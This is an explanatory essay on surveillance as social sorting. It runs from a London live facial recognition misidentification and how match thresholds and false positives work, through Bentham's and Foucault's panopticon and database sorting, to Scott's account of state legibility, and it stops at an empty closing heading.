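# Surveillance as social sorting: how cameras and databases decide who is suspected and watched

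## What social sorting is and how a surveillance system does it

Social sorting is the use of surveillance to put people into categories that are then treated differently. An immigration office does this when it ranks applicants, and a police force does it when it checks faces in a street against a list of suspects. Earlier theories of surveillance took the prison as their model. Sociologists developed the idea of social sorting from the 1990s onward because surveillance can create or deepen inequality between groups even when it reveals nobody's secrets.

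A police stop in London shows the parts of such a system. James Ball recounts in *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* (2026) that Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner in his thirties, walked out of London Bridge station on 23 February 2024. He had just finished a shift with Street Fathers, a charity that tries to keep teenagers away from knife crime. A police camera captured his face, and software compared it with a watchlist, the set of face images that police use to check people passing a camera. The software reported a possible match. Officers pulled him aside and told him he was a "wanted man".

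The police had stopped Thompson in mistake for his brother. Thompson later took the Metropolitan Police to court, and the fullest account of the stop is in the High Court judgment, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). A court had issued a warrant for the brother for breach of bail, after an allegation that he had caused Thompson grievous bodily harm. The officers doubted that they had the right person, but they still questioned Thompson, made him prove who he was, and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. They let him go after checking the police computer's information on his brother and seeing Thompson's passport photograph on his phone. Big Brother Watch, the civil liberties group whose director joined him in the case, says in *Met Police face major legal challenge over use of live facial recognition*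 that the stop lasted almost 30 minutes and that he had shown several identity documents. The judges dismissed the challenge, which by then concerned a later version of the force's policy and not the stop itself.

The sociologist David Lyon, in *Surveillance* (2025), defines surveillance as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" to influence, manage, protect or direct people. This covers much more than police cameras, and the purpose can be care as well as control, as when a health authority tracks an outbreak. Classification means placing a person in a category based on recorded features, whether a clerk or a computer does it. Classification by itself changes nothing for the person. It becomes social sorting when people in different categories are treated differently, as when, in Lyon's example, a wealthy country ranks foreign students by their "desirability" as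 immigrants.

The system at London Bridge sorted people into two categories, those who set off an alert and those who did not. If a person doesn't set off an alert, the system immediately deletes their facial data and blurs their face on the operator's screen. An alert brings a police officer. The software had compared Thompson's face with the face of one particular man, so this was not categorical suspicion in the strict sense, which means suspecting a person because of the group they appear to belong to rather than what they did. Alerts like his can still fall more heavily on one group than on another, but a single stop can't show whether they do.

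### Sorting without exposure

The deletion rule protects the privacy of passers-by, but it doesn't affect which streets get the cameras. If the police parked their camera vans only in poor districts, nearly all of the people scanned or mistakenly stopped would be poor, even if no records leaked.

Commercial systems work the same way. *Digitising Surveillance* (Graham and Wood, 2003) describes call centres that recognise a caller's number, estimate how much profit the caller brings, and answer the most profitable customers first while others wait on hold. The company already holds the data and shows it to nobody outside. Callers are unlikely to know that they have been ranked, so those kept waiting are unlikely to object.

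Graham and Wood conclude that privacy is an inadequate concept for addressing social sorting. They argue that it descends from ideas about property and the household and that its politics centre on individual liberty, while the harm that concerns them is a widening gap between groups and between places. Lyon more mildly calls an appeal to privacy a partial response, because much digital surveillance now operates through a data infrastructure that reaches far beyond identifiable individuals. Lyon's view seems more accurate, because sorting depends on personal data, and a rule that stops the police from collecting images of faces also stops them from sorting by those images. But a privacy rule provides no way to test whether the remaining collection falls evenly.

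Sorting is not wrong in itself. The Metropolitan Police also put missing people on watchlists, and a family searching for a relative would want the software to pick out that face. Graham and Wood stress that designers can use the same systems to exclude people or to help them past social barriers, though they expected the spread of privatised services to push most systems towards excluding people.

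### From the camera to the alarm

Algorithmic surveillance is surveillance in which software classifies, compares or predicts, instead of only recording for a human viewer. Graham and Wood set out its stages as a chain in which each stage adds parts to the one before:

- Classification: a sensor and a database.
- Comparison: the sensor and the first database, plus software and a second database.
- Prediction or reaction: all of these, plus an alarm or a weapon.

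A town-centre camera whose pictures a guard watches and a computer stores is digital, but it is not algorithmic. It becomes algorithmic when somebody adds software that compares the faces with a database of suspects. Patient records make the same passage once software checks them for signs of disease risk and sorts the patients automatically. (The first stage is a little loose, since as Graham and Wood write it there is no software in it. It is better read as the base on which the other two rest.)

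In Thompson's case the camera was the sensor, its captured images were the first database, the watchlist was the second, and the alert to officers was the reaction. A system can also make predictions without a list of names, by comparing people with a pattern of behaviour. Graham and Wood describe a crowd-management system called Cromatica, which followed blobs of colour across video frames. Its developers piloted it on the London Underground, and it attracted attention as a way to prevent suicides, because people about to kill themselves tend to wait on the platform for at least ten minutes and let trains go by. At the extreme, perimeter defences link the detection of movement to an automatic lethal response, which Graham and Wood call "death without explanation or appeal".

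People still exercise judgement in this chain, but much of it moves from the moment of watching to the earlier work of designing and programming the system. People also make decisions outside the chain, which runs only from the sensor to the alarm. Beforehand, they choose where to put the sensor and whose details go into the second database. Once the alarm sounds, they decide what to do about it.

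### How facial recognition compares faces

Facial recognition software estimates how alike two faces are. It first has to find a face in the picture, a step called detection. In FaceIt, a product that British authorities were piloting in the early 2000s, one routine looked for face-like objects, another checked whether each one was a face, and a third evened out the light and shade. The software then turns the facial features into a template, a set of numbers that it can compare with others. Current systems learn to do this by training on large collections of images, as POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, explains in a 2026 briefing.

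The software calculates a similarity score for each pair of templates. If a watchlist holds n templates, w₁ to wₙ, and a passer-by's template is x, the software computes every score from s(x, w₁) to s(x, wₙ) and raises an alert for a possible match if the highest exceeds a set threshold. The Metropolitan Police used a threshold of 0.6 when Thompson walked past and have used 0.64 since 25 July 2024. The scores measure resemblance, so a score of 0.64 does not mean there is a 64 per cent chance that two pictures show the same person.

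After an alert, trained officers compare the two images and decide whether the match is "viable" and whether to do anything about it.

A false positive is a reported match between two different people, as happened to Thompson. A false negative is a failure to report a match when the person is on the list. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. No setting of a given system eliminates both, so choosing a setting means deciding how many false alerts to accept to avoid missing one suspect.

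The consequences of an error also depend on the type of matching. One-to-one matching, or verification, checks whether a person is who they claim to be by comparing them with a single stored record. In Graham and Wood's example, frequent business travellers carried a card that recorded their hand geometry and skipped the ordinary immigration queue by putting a hand in a reader at the airport. A false positive there lets an impostor through, and a false negative sends the rightful cardholder back to the queue. One-to-many matching, or identification, compares one face with every face in a database, and a false positive identifies the wrong person.

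One-to-many matching also creates many more chances of a false match. If the probability of a false match in a single comparison is p, and the comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one false match against a list of N people is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, or roughly N × p when p is very small. With an invented p of one in ten million, someone who is not on a list of 1,000 people has a one in 10,000 chance of a false match, and a list of 10,000 people raises that to one in 1,000. Testers measure this risk as the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a candidate. Independence is a simplifying assumption that does not hold in some cases, such as when a man's brother is on the list.

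British police use one-to-many matching in three forms. Live facial recognition matches passers-by in real time, as at London Bridge, and 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using it by March 2026. In retrospective facial recognition, investigators take an image from a security camera, a phone or social media after an event and search for a match in the Police National Database, which holds more than 16.5 million facial records. The software lists the most similar faces, and an operator checks them before passing any match on. In officer-initiated facial recognition, which the police call operator-initiated, an officer photographs a person on a phone and an app searches for a match, mainly to identify people who cannot or will not give their name. South Wales and Gwent Police already use it, and the Metropolitan Police are trialling it. The trial involved 100 officers by November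 2026, according to Big Brother Watch (2026), which opposes it.

These forms of facial recognition differ in whether a person chooses whose face is checked. A live camera captures everyone who crosses its field of view. The officer-initiated tool is for officers who "decide they need to take an image", according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition* page, so an officer has already singled somebody out before the software is used.

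### Where unequal scrutiny can enter

Officials and software allocate scrutiny at four points: placing (where the sensors go), listing (who is on the list), matching (whom the software flags) and acting (what officials then do). Inequality can enter at any of these points, even if the other three are faultless.

The police scanned Thompson's face because he passed a camera they had put near London Bridge. The policy the force adopted in September 2024, nearly seven months after his stop, allows live facial recognition at crime hotspots, at certain protected events and sites, and where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will appear. Holgate and Farbey explain that the force finds hotspots by laying a grid of hexagons with 200-metre sides over London. It scores each hexagon by the number of crimes over three years, the harm they did and the number of days on which they occurred,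 and adjusts for the neighbouring hexagons. A hotspot is an area in the top quarter of its own police command area, by crime rate or by how fast crime is rising, so even a command area with little crime will have hotspots.

Suppose the software wrongly flags one in every 10,000 faces, regardless of who the person is. A group whose members pass cameras five times as often as other people will get five times as many false alerts per person. This inequality comes entirely from where the cameras are placed, so making the software fairer will not remove it. It is not necessarily unjust, since people who live among more crime may also gain more from the policing.

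The brother was on the watchlist because a court wanted him. Under the 2024 policy, a hotspot watchlist can include people wanted by the courts and people reasonably suspected of one of the offences typical of the place. The permitted offence types range from terrorism to theft, drugs and immigration offences. If one group faces more arrests and warrants than its conduct justifies, it will also be overrepresented on the list, and even a perfectly accurate camera won't correct that, because it finds the people who are listed. The choice of database matters as much in retrospective searches. POST notes that in 2024 police forces were found to have searched the passport database, which holds images of more than 45 million people. Such a search intrudes on the privacy of far more people than a search of police records. It may also be more equal, because it spreads the risk of a false match well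 beyond people the police already know.

At the matching stage, Thompson's score passed the threshold because he looks like his brother. Siblings are hard for any face-matching software to tell apart, so his stop is weak evidence of whether this software treats racial groups differently. It would if it tended to give higher scores to unrelated people from one group than from another, because a single threshold would then produce more false positives in that group. Only controlled tests on many faces can show whether it does.

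Officers then decide how to respond to an alert. Under the 2024 policy, an alert must not automatically lead to a stop and is not by itself sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention, but officers are generally expected to speak to the person. These encounters can vary widely. Of two people with identical scores, one may get a brief apology and the other a demand for fingerprints. If that difference follows race, age or dress, the inequality arises from how officers act after the software has finished.

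The best-known defence of automation is that algorithmic systems could eliminate discrimination. The sociologist Gary Marx argued in 1995, as Graham and Wood report, that a racist officer cannot arrest whichever Black man he likes if a machine decides whether he is the wanted man. The argument has force at the matching stage, where a consistent rule replaces an officer's hunch about a face in the crowd, but police still decide where to place the cameras and whom to put on the watchlist. It also assumes that officers will defer to the machine when it clears a man and think for themselves when it wrongly picks one out. At London Bridge, officers doubted the match but still threatened Thompson with arrest.

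## The theory: from Foucault's panopticon to sorting by database

Earlier theorists of surveillance took as their model the panopticon, a prison that existed mostly on paper. Samuel Bentham had the idea for it, and his brother Jeremy, the English philosopher, described it in a series of letters from Russia in 1786. Its cells form a ring around an inspector's lodge. Each cell has a window in its outer wall and a light iron grating on the inner side, so the inspector can see by daylight whatever the prisoner is doing. Partitions keep the prisoners from seeing one another. They can't see the inspector either, so they must assume that he may be watching.

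Bentham thought the plan would suit hospitals, schools and workhouses equally well, as Boyne recounts in *Post-Panopticism* (2000). He spent years trying to persuade the British government to fund such a prison, with himself as governor and contractor. The prison eventually built on his London site had a different design, which was so confusing that the warders chalked marks on the walls to find their way.

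### Discipline by uncertainty

For a century and a half, hardly anyone but prison administrators and reformers took an interest in the panopticon. Then the French philosopher Michel Foucault made it the emblem of a theory of power in *Discipline and Punish* (1975). He argued that because prisoners can't tell whether the inspector is in his lodge, they have to behave all the time, and after a while they monitor themselves. The prison then works even when the lodge is empty, a result Foucault called "the automatic functioning of power".

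Foucault saw in the panopticon a new way of controlling people, by training and correcting them instead of inflicting pain as earlier rulers had. He argued that this kind of control had spread from the prison to schools, barracks, hospitals and factories. The closed-circuit television (CCTV) cameras that went up over British shopping streets in the 1990s resembled the panopticon, because people in the street could see the cameras but couldn't tell whether an operator was looking at the screen. Some sociologists wrote of an "electronic panopticon", as Norris and McCahill note in *CCTV* (2006).

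Foucault's mechanism works only through the mind of the person being watched. He describes the inmate's state as "conscious and permanent visibility". Most critics had objected to "permanent", since a street camera catches people only in passing, but Yar (2003), in *Panoptic Power and the Pathologisation of Vision*, thinks "conscious" matters more. A person who doesn't know about a camera, or has stopped thinking about it, has no reason to behave differently.

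### Records instead of walls

Theorists who came after Foucault first dropped the idea that the panopticon needed a building. The American communications scholar Oscar Gandy argued in *The Panoptic Sort* (1993) that the only limits on Foucault's model were the ideas of a physical prison and of surveillance by eye. In a passage that Graham and Wood quote, he wrote that with electronic networks, observation was "no longer limited to line of sight". He used the term "panoptic sort" for rating and ranking people by the information held on them in databases.

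Gandy kept Foucault's sequence, in which somebody observes people, classifies them and judges them against a norm. But the observer is now a company that looks at people's transactions and judges them with an offer or a refusal. Lyon's introduction to *Surveillance as Social Sorting* (2003) credits Gandy with showing how database marketers "cream off some and cut off others". The historian Mark Poster had adapted Foucault in a similar way in 1990, describing a "superpanopticon", a system "without walls, windows, towers or guards".

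The French philosopher Gilles Deleuze went further in a short essay that appeared in English in 1992. A prisoner is one body in one cell, but the same person appears in databases separately as a borrower, a patient, a driver and a shopper. Deleuze called these partial selves "dividuals". An organisation deals with whichever one it holds. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, has judged a credit record and may know nothing about the applicant as a patient or a parent.

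Foucault's panopticon works only if the prisoner knows about the inspector, because he changes his behaviour when he is unsure whether he is being watched. The sorting Gandy describes doesn't require that knowledge. A company can use a customer's record to put her in a low-value category and give her a worse offer without her knowing or changing her behaviour. Evidence that people ignore surveillance therefore counts heavily against Foucault's mechanism but hardly at all against Gandy's.

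Deleuze also believed that schools, hospitals, factories and prisons were in "more or less terminal decline" as places of discipline. Boyne calls that exaggerated, which seems right, since prisons in particular have not disappeared.

In 2000, the Canadian sociologists Kevin Haggerty and Richard Ericson described how scattered records come together in a "surveillant assemblage", in which previously separate systems join up. Surveillance by any one system is often "a mile wide but only an inch deep", a phrase Jewkes quotes in *High-Tech Solutions to Low-Tech Crimes*, but it gains depth when someone connects that system to others.

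Jewkes illustrates this with a British police search in 2003 for a 12-year-old girl who had disappeared with a man she met online. The police could trace the man's phone to within a few metres, and they had asked credit card companies to alert them when he used his card, which he did to buy airline tickets. They assembled this surveillance when they needed it, using phone and card systems that do not exist to follow suspects. Unlike the panopticon, it had no inspector watching from a central lodge. Most people would want the police to use such surveillance in a case like this.

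### Sorting as the purpose

In the opening chapter of the 2003 book, Lyon argues that organisations gather personal data to "plan, predict, and prevent", and that they do so by classifying people and assessing the risk or value of each class. In his account, watching is a means of sorting people, and the codes that mark their categories act as "invisible doors", which let some people into an event, a service or a country and keep others out.

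His clearest example is marketing by postcode. A Canadian firm, Compusearch, divided the country's population into groups such as "Urban Elite" and "Big City Stress". It described one cluster of the elite as affluent, middle-aged professional families in large houses with small mortgages, and "Big City Stress" as inner-city districts with very high unemployment and "a significant but mixed 'ethnic' presence". Marketers matched the groups to postcodes and gave the promising ones special deals and better after-sales service. A well-paid nurse in a poor district is treated like the rest of her district. If districts divide along racial lines, the sorting tracks race even when no one looks up hers.

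Lyon also applies the argument to policing. In 2001 the Toronto police fitted their cars with laptops that could search police files, driving licence records and lists of suspects, along with software meant to indicate where an offender might strike next. Lyon worries that the maps of risk behind such systems rest on stereotypes about places and people. He cites Ericson and Haggerty's view that the categories cannot be impartial, because the institutions that produce them already value young and old, rich and poor, black and white differently.

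Lyon doesn't think anyone planned this. He says that seeing surveillance as sorting makes it look less sinister, since sorting needs no conspiracy, and that human life would be unthinkable without categories. Sorting doesn't need a computer either. Lyon (2007) gives the example of apartheid South Africa, where the state's system for classifying the population shut black people out of opportunities.

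The weak point is the evidence. A marketing firm's description of its own clusters shows that its clients intended to treat people differently, but not how much worse the service in "Big City Stress" was, or whether people there lost anything they would have noticed or wanted.

### Why a street camera is only partly panoptic

The criminologist Clive Norris, who spent much of the 1990s studying British camera systems, thought that people were too quick to call them panopticons. In his view, nobody could determine how far a camera system resembled Bentham's prison without studying it in practice.

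Armstrong and Norris, in *The Maximum Surveillance Society*, start from the sociologist James Rule's picture of a society under total surveillance, in which a single system watches everyone, keeps everything and punishes every breach at once. They then take from another sociologist, Christopher Dandeker, four ways of measuring how near a real system comes to it:

- how many people the files cover, and in how much detail;
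- whether the files are all in one place;
- how fast information travels;
- how often the system comes into contact with the people it covers.

Cameras in Britain did well only on the last of these. They were everywhere, but they belonged to many separate bodies with their own purposes, which Armstrong and Norris call "lots of little brothers". To count as part of total surveillance, an image of a person would also have to lead to "a named dossier" on them.

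The inspector in Bentham's panopticon knows who is in each cell and has a record to judge him by, whereas a camera operator mostly sees strangers. Only 6 per cent of the observations that Norris and McCahill studied were based on personal knowledge of the individual on the screen. An operator who can't identify people can't build up a history of their conduct or correct their behaviour over time, so he has little to go on but their appearance.

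The watching was also patchy. A city-centre system with 20 cameras takes in about 43 million pictures a day, according to *CCTV and the Social Structuring of Surveillance*. No team of operators can look at more than a small fraction of those, and most places don't have a team. In Norris and McCahill's 2002 survey of a south London high street, staff watched the screens only irregularly in 38 of the 49 systems whose managers answered the question, and around the clock in five.

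Even an operator who is watching may do nothing. In the panopticon, prisoners behave in large part because they know that any breach of the rules will bring a response. On the high street, only two of the businesses could send their pictures to the police. A shopping street also lacks the drills, timetables and punishments that train prisoners into the required habits.

Finally, many people did not know they were on camera. Jason Ditton's study of Glasgow, cited by Yar and by Norris and McCahill, found that 33 per cent of people questioned in the city centre were aware of the cameras three months after installation, and 41 per cent after 15 months. Researchers in Berlin found that two-thirds of 35 shopping malls with cameras did not advertise them.

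*Algorithmic Surveillance* (Norris, 1995) had already described what could close most of these gaps, at a time when software that read number plates was still a novelty. A computer can examine every picture without losing attention. If it finds a match in a database, it can supply the stranger's name and record. It can also send an alarm without waiting for an operator to decide that something is worth reporting.

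One of his examples is an ancient bridge with a weight limit of 7.5 tons. Software measured the length and axle weight of the 6,000 vehicles that crossed each day and started a video camera whenever a lorry was too heavy. It caught 12 lorries in its first ten minutes, and within a few months about 80 drivers faced prosecution.

Such a system removes discretion, an official's freedom to decide whether and how to apply a rule. An officer at the roadside considers how serious the offence is, whether the driver is sorry and what else needs doing that day. Norris's local constable ignored elderly motorists who parked illegally in the High Street, which also suited the shopkeepers. Software returns only a yes or a no, and the driver gets a summons by post. Norris feared that the police would lose public goodwill as a result. They depend on it because most crimes are solved by victims and witnesses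 who name the culprit.

Live facial recognition has since partly given cameras the database link that Norris described. At London Bridge, the software could identify people only if the watchlist already held their pictures, and everyone else stayed anonymous. It therefore comes close to a panopticon for people on the list, while it only sorts the rest of the crowd. Retrospective searches weaken this distinction because they can identify a stranger days later. Officers still decide whether to stop somebody, so the software's result determines only whom they look at.

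### Distance, discretion and the paying customer

Norris was writing mainly about the police. Graham and Wood find the same two changes, the end of distance and the decline of discretion, in services that people pay for. Digital systems let an organisation monitor and judge people from far away with almost no delay. Software makes the judgement, and it may have been written years earlier in another country for a different customer. When it applies a harsh rule, people have no clerk to argue with.

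The shift to automated sorting was under way at South West Water in the mid-1990s. Staff could bring up a caller's whole history of bills, payments and letters, and treat someone who kept defaulting differently from someone who had defaulted once. Staff still decided how to treat each caller, whereas in call queues that rank callers by profit, software decides before anyone picks up the phone.

Graham and Wood give a political explanation for why organisations use this power to rank people. Governments were privatising public services, and services that everyone received as citizens were giving way to markets that distinguish between users by their ability to pay, their risk or their eligibility. Surveillance lets operators make these distinctions at little expense. An operator that couldn't tell its users apart would have to offer them all the same service.

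Graham and Wood's most detailed example is road pricing. Singapore charged drivers electronically to enter the city centre, London was about to follow in February 2003, and private companies had built toll roads in cities from Toronto to Manila that only cars with an electronic transponder could use. On the I-15 highway in San Diego, software raised the price of the premium lanes when traffic in them slowed, so that enough drivers left to get the rest moving again. Graham and Wood say that this removes "cash-poor / time-rich users" for the benefit of people with more money than time. They report that Hong Kong's government considered a similar scheme because chief executives were tired of walking the last half mile to meetings in the heat.

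Road pricing has a reasonable defence, and Graham and Wood concede part of it when they mention the environmental benefits. Congestion also rations road space, by making everyone wait, including bus passengers. Whether a charge hurts the poor depends on who was driving before and on what the government does with the money. Graham and Wood give no figures for either.

The border example shows privilege more plainly. A hand-scanning scheme that let frequent business travellers skip the immigration queue had 70,000 participants by 1999, and the American immigration service planned to extend it worldwide. Over the same period, governments were introducing new controls against refugees and illegal immigrants. The same databases can speed some travellers through and hold others back, so a study of only those held back would miss the privileges that sorting gives to others.

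They expected the same to happen in insurance. Health and life insurers have traditionally pooled risks, so that people who turn out to be healthy pay for those who don't. If insurers could read genetic records, low-risk customers could leave the pool for cheaper cover, and those likely to fall seriously ill might be unable to get any. The harm here comes from accuracy, because a perfect test would break up the pool faster than a poor one.

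Graham and Wood insist that none of this follows from the technology, which they call ambivalent. The water company's screen could as easily show staff which customers need a payment plan as which ones to answer curtly. They expected privatisation to push most systems towards exclusion, a causal claim that could be checked by comparing public and private operators using similar software. They offer several examples that fit, but nearly all come from commercial or commercialising services.

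They also acknowledge that the surveillance of their day often failed. The London borough of Newham had made no arrests with its facial recognition system, and a trial at Palm Beach airport had a failure rate of 53 per cent. Police forces now make arrests with the technology, so criticism that relied on such failures no longer holds. But the argument about sorting gets stronger as the software improves.

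### The case for the machine

Police discretion allows both leniency and discrimination, though theorists of surveillance tend to emphasize the leniency. An officer who can let a contrite driver off can also refuse to see contrition in young black men. This supports Gary Marx's claim that automation could take the choice away from a racist officer.

Norris makes the same case at more length, arguing against his own side. Police researchers had long known that officers stopped and searched young men, especially black men from the inner cities, far more than others. He writes that if officers deal informally with one group's offences and prosecute another's, the result is discrimination. Automated enforcement offered "a justice that is blind to the age, race and gender of offenders", though he doubts that anyone would thank the police for it.

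Suppose two groups each contain 100 speeding drivers, and officers catch 20 from one and 10 from the other. A camera that catches every speeder will fine 100 from each. This removes the disparity, but the group that officers used to single out now pays five times as many fines as before, and the other group pays ten times as many. As Norris says, the first group will feel that it is getting more of the same.

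Marx's argument applies best to the bridge, because the software weighs every vehicle and applies the same limit to all of them. Automation can equalise the enforcement of a rule that covers everybody, but it does much less for equality when it enforces a watchlist, because officials have already chosen whom to look for.

Graham and Wood reply to Marx on other grounds. They say automated systems can make old problems worse because people trust computers to be objective and so accept figures that serve a partisan view. The systems also rank people without their knowledge, whereas someone an officer stops in the street at least knows about it.

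Both points are fair, but they don't quite answer Marx's claim, which compared a machine with a biased officer. Showing that the machine has faults doesn't show that it has more than the officer. To settle the question, somebody would have to measure the errors of both for each group.

### What is left of the panopticon

Surveillance by database may seem to make Bentham's prison obsolete as a model, and Boyne reviews the arguments for abandoning it. The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman argued that rich societies keep order by tempting people to consume, and use surveillance mainly to guard their borders. Other writers say that people now police themselves so reliably that inspectors are unnecessary, or that organisations prefer predicting trouble to watching for it. Thomas Mathiesen, a Norwegian sociologist, pointed out that on television millions of people watch a few, the reverse of the panopticon.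 Close surveillance also often fails to make people docile, as prison riots show.

Boyne partly accepts each of these but still wants to keep the concept. He replies to Bauman that temptation depends on surveillance. A 1996 survey of 140 European retailers by the consultants KPMG found that 61 per cent had customer databases, and most of those routinely added sales data from sources such as loyalty cards. Prediction has always been part of why people are watched, in medicine and insurance as much as in policing. So he proposes to treat the panopticon as an ideal type, a deliberately one-sided model that researchers can compare with real places, though none matches it. He even suggests printing the word with a line through it, to show readers both the idea and its inaccuracy.

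In the workplace study that Boyne discusses most fully, an American electronics company built a factory almost entirely of glass and had its workers score one another at monthly meetings, with the scores going to a central database. Workers came to distrust the scheme. Some teams used it to protect their members and punish the over-zealous, and managers gradually returned to ordinary supervision. Boyne accepts that the panopticon failed there as a method, but adds that the scheme's designers had plainly wanted a panopticon.

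The panopticon can be defended as an ideal type, but it then describes what managers would like surveillance to do to people rather than what it does. No counter-example can refute an ideal type, and a system's resemblance to one is not evidence that anybody has become more obedient. Armstrong and Norris use the model well because they say what they would measure.

Norris and McCahill complain that writers on surveillance work very abstractly and can "mistake rhetoric for reality", ignoring what the people who run the systems do. Yar argues that those who apply the panopticon to public places have not met their "burden of proof". He thinks even the Glasgow figures would not meet it, because people can know about something without acting on it. Most people know that smoking causes cancer, yet many smoke. Someone crossing a road or buying bread focuses on the traffic or the change and treats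 the cameras as background.

Yar's alternative also needs evidence. His one worked example of people resisting the cameras is a group of activists who perform plays in front of them, and he admits that it is only suggestive. The same complaint applies to the theorists of databases. Graham and Wood write that automated systems have a strong potential to fix people's identities as deviant, but readers can't tell from this how often it happens.

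Still, the theory yields claims that evidence could overturn:

- Cameras discipline people who know about them. Behaviour should then change where people notice the cameras and stay the same where they don't, whether or not anyone is at the screens.
- Human watchers suspect categories. If so, age, race and dress should predict whom operators follow better than conduct does, and the groups they follow most should turn out to be doing wrong less often when officers check.
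- Software removes the bias of the person it replaces. Marx's claim fails at the matching stage if, at the same threshold, innocent people from one group set off more false alerts than innocent people from another.
- Bias survives automation by moving elsewhere. Even with equal error rates, stops should then remain unequal wherever placing or listing is uneven. A bare count of stops can't separate these causes.
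- Past scrutiny justifies more scrutiny. Places and people with long records should attract further attention even when their underlying conduct is no worse than that of others.
- Sorting harms people who never learn of it. Waiting times, prices or decisions should differ between categories although neither group reports anything unusual, so a survey would miss the harm and an audit of the system might find it.
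- The aim matters more than the technology. An organisation that keeps its software and changes what it asks the software to find should see the burden fall on different people. If the same people keep losing, Graham and Wood were too hopeful about ambivalence.

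## Scott on legibility, and whether it describes machine classification

Gandy and Lyon studied organisations that already had categories for people. James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) explains how governments acquired such categories and what happened when they enforced them. Scott, an American political scientist, set out to learn why the state always seemed to be the enemy of "people who move around", such as nomads, vagrants and runaway slaves. He came to see the state's attempts to settle them as part of a wider pursuit of legibility, which means simplifying and standardising a society so that a central authority can understand and manage it.

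Rulers without legibility governed clumsily. The French crown in the 17th century knew too little about its subjects' property to match taxes to what they could pay. No community paid more than a third of its assessment for the main land tax. To make up the shortfall, the crown forced people to lend it money, sold offices and billeted soldiers on towns, often ruining them.

### A forest to fit the tables

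Scott's model for the whole process is the scientific forestry that developed in Prussia and Saxony between about 1765 and 1800. Officials there wanted a steady income from timber and feared a shortage of wood. They began by deciding to count only saleable wood, which left out the leaves that villagers fed to cattle, the bark they used for medicine and the grazing under the trees.

To count the trees in a sample plot by size, Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through it side by side, carrying nails in five colours for five sizes of tree. They marked every tree with a nail, and he subtracted the nails left over from the number they had started with. Mathematicians calculated how much wood a standard tree, or *Normalbaum*, of each size would hold. Foresters put the results into tables, which an official could use to estimate a forest's yield without leaving his office.

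Finally, the foresters changed the forest to suit the tables. They cleared the undergrowth, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. Real trees came to resemble the standard tree, and an inexperienced crew could manage them by following a few rules.

The first crop of Norway spruce did extremely well. A crop could take 80 years to mature, so problems became obvious only after the second planting. The foresters had removed the dead wood and undergrowth that fed the soil, pests that specialised in spruce multiplied, and storms could flatten whole stands. Production fell by 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of pure spruce. Foresters put up nesting boxes to replace the hollow trees they had removed, and local schoolchildren tended ant colonies.

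That figure compares later spruce with earlier spruce, so it doesn't show that the old mixed forest produced more timber. The peasants' losses are better evidence for a theory of sorting, because peasants lost grazing, food and medicines while the plantations were still a commercial success.

### Surnames and land registers

States did much the same with people. In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines, Narciso Clavería, ordered Filipinos to take permanent surnames from an alphabetical catalogue. Each town received a few pages, so in some towns everyone's surname began with the same letter. Teachers had to stop pupils from using any other family name, and officials and priests had to refuse documents that lacked the official one. Clavería forecast that a tax register based on the names might cost 20,000 pesos and bring in at least 100,000 a year. But clerks rarely wrote down people's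 previous names, which made it very hard to trace who had owned property or paid tax before the change.

Land registers remade property in a similar way. Scott describes a composite village, based on practices in Southeast Asia, where a family farms a plot in the main season, everyone may graze animals on it after the harvest, and the village redistributes the land every seven years. A tax official wants one owner for each plot. Governments seldom tried to record such customs and instead made individual ownership the law, so the villagers who had shared the land no longer appeared in the record. Standard measures met more resistance. French shoppers and traders kept using the old units for decades, often marking them on their new metre sticks.

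An organisation that sorts people may not only treat them differently but also change them until they fit their category. Filipinos acquired surnames because they could not deal with the state without one. Scott writes that official categories become "an authoritative tune to which most of the population must dance". He also notes that an error in an official document can have more power than an unreported truth, because courts and officials act on documents.

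In most of Scott's examples, officials make people more alike, whereas sorting means treating them differently. The two are compatible, because an official has to put people on a common scale before ranking them. Compusearch could compare "Urban Elite" with "Big City Stress" only after describing every district by the same few measures.

### Practical knowledge and the four conditions

Official records leave out what Scott calls mētis, a Greek word for practical skill gained from experience. A ship's captain can cross an ocean by the general rules of navigation, but hands over to a local pilot near a port because the pilot knows its currents and sandbars. Norris's constable, who knew which badly parked cars to ignore, had some of this skill. Formal systems depend on such unwritten knowledge, which is why production nearly stops in a work-to-rule strike, when workers follow every regulation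 exactly.

Scott wanted to explain disasters on the scale of Soviet collectivisation, China's Great Leap Forward and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian villagers. He argues that a full disaster requires four conditions together:

- **Administrative ordering:** officials simplify nature and society, which gives them the capacity to redesign it.
- **High-modernist ideology:** planners have an uncritical faith that science can supply a rational design for social life.
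- **An authoritarian state:** rulers are willing and able to impose the design by force.
- **A prostrate civil society:** people lack the means to resist.

He considers the first condition harmless without the others, and calls such simplifications "the unremarkable tools of modern statecraft".

The tools that make people legible to the state also support welfare, voting and legal protection. A government can't vaccinate everybody if it doesn't know who they are. A network of sample hospitals allowed the US Centers for Disease Control in Atlanta to identify AIDS and Legionnaires' disease. Even the medieval English peasant, who had good reason to stay off the tax collector's list, wanted the clerk to identify him correctly once he had paid, so that he wouldn't be taxed twice.

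Being uncounted can therefore harm people. Someone without a birth certificate or identity card may have no legal standing, and someone without a deed may be unable to defend a home in court. Prussia emancipated its Jews only on condition that they took surnames. Local knowledge doesn't protect everyone either. In Scott's composite village, women who have married in but have no children get no food during a severe famine and must return to their native villages. A distant official with a list of residents might treat them better than their neighbours do.

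Scott makes the opposite case with a map that Amsterdam's statistics office produced in May 1941, under Nazi occupation. Each dot stood for ten Jews. The map and lists of residents guided the round-ups, and the occupiers eventually deported 65,000 people. Part of the information came from the city's population registry, and Dutch registries were exceptionally thorough. Scott says the same records could in principle have helped officials feed the Jews. That is true, but a register can pass to a government its compilers never meant to serve, so their good intentions are only a partial defence of it.

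### Categories learned from data

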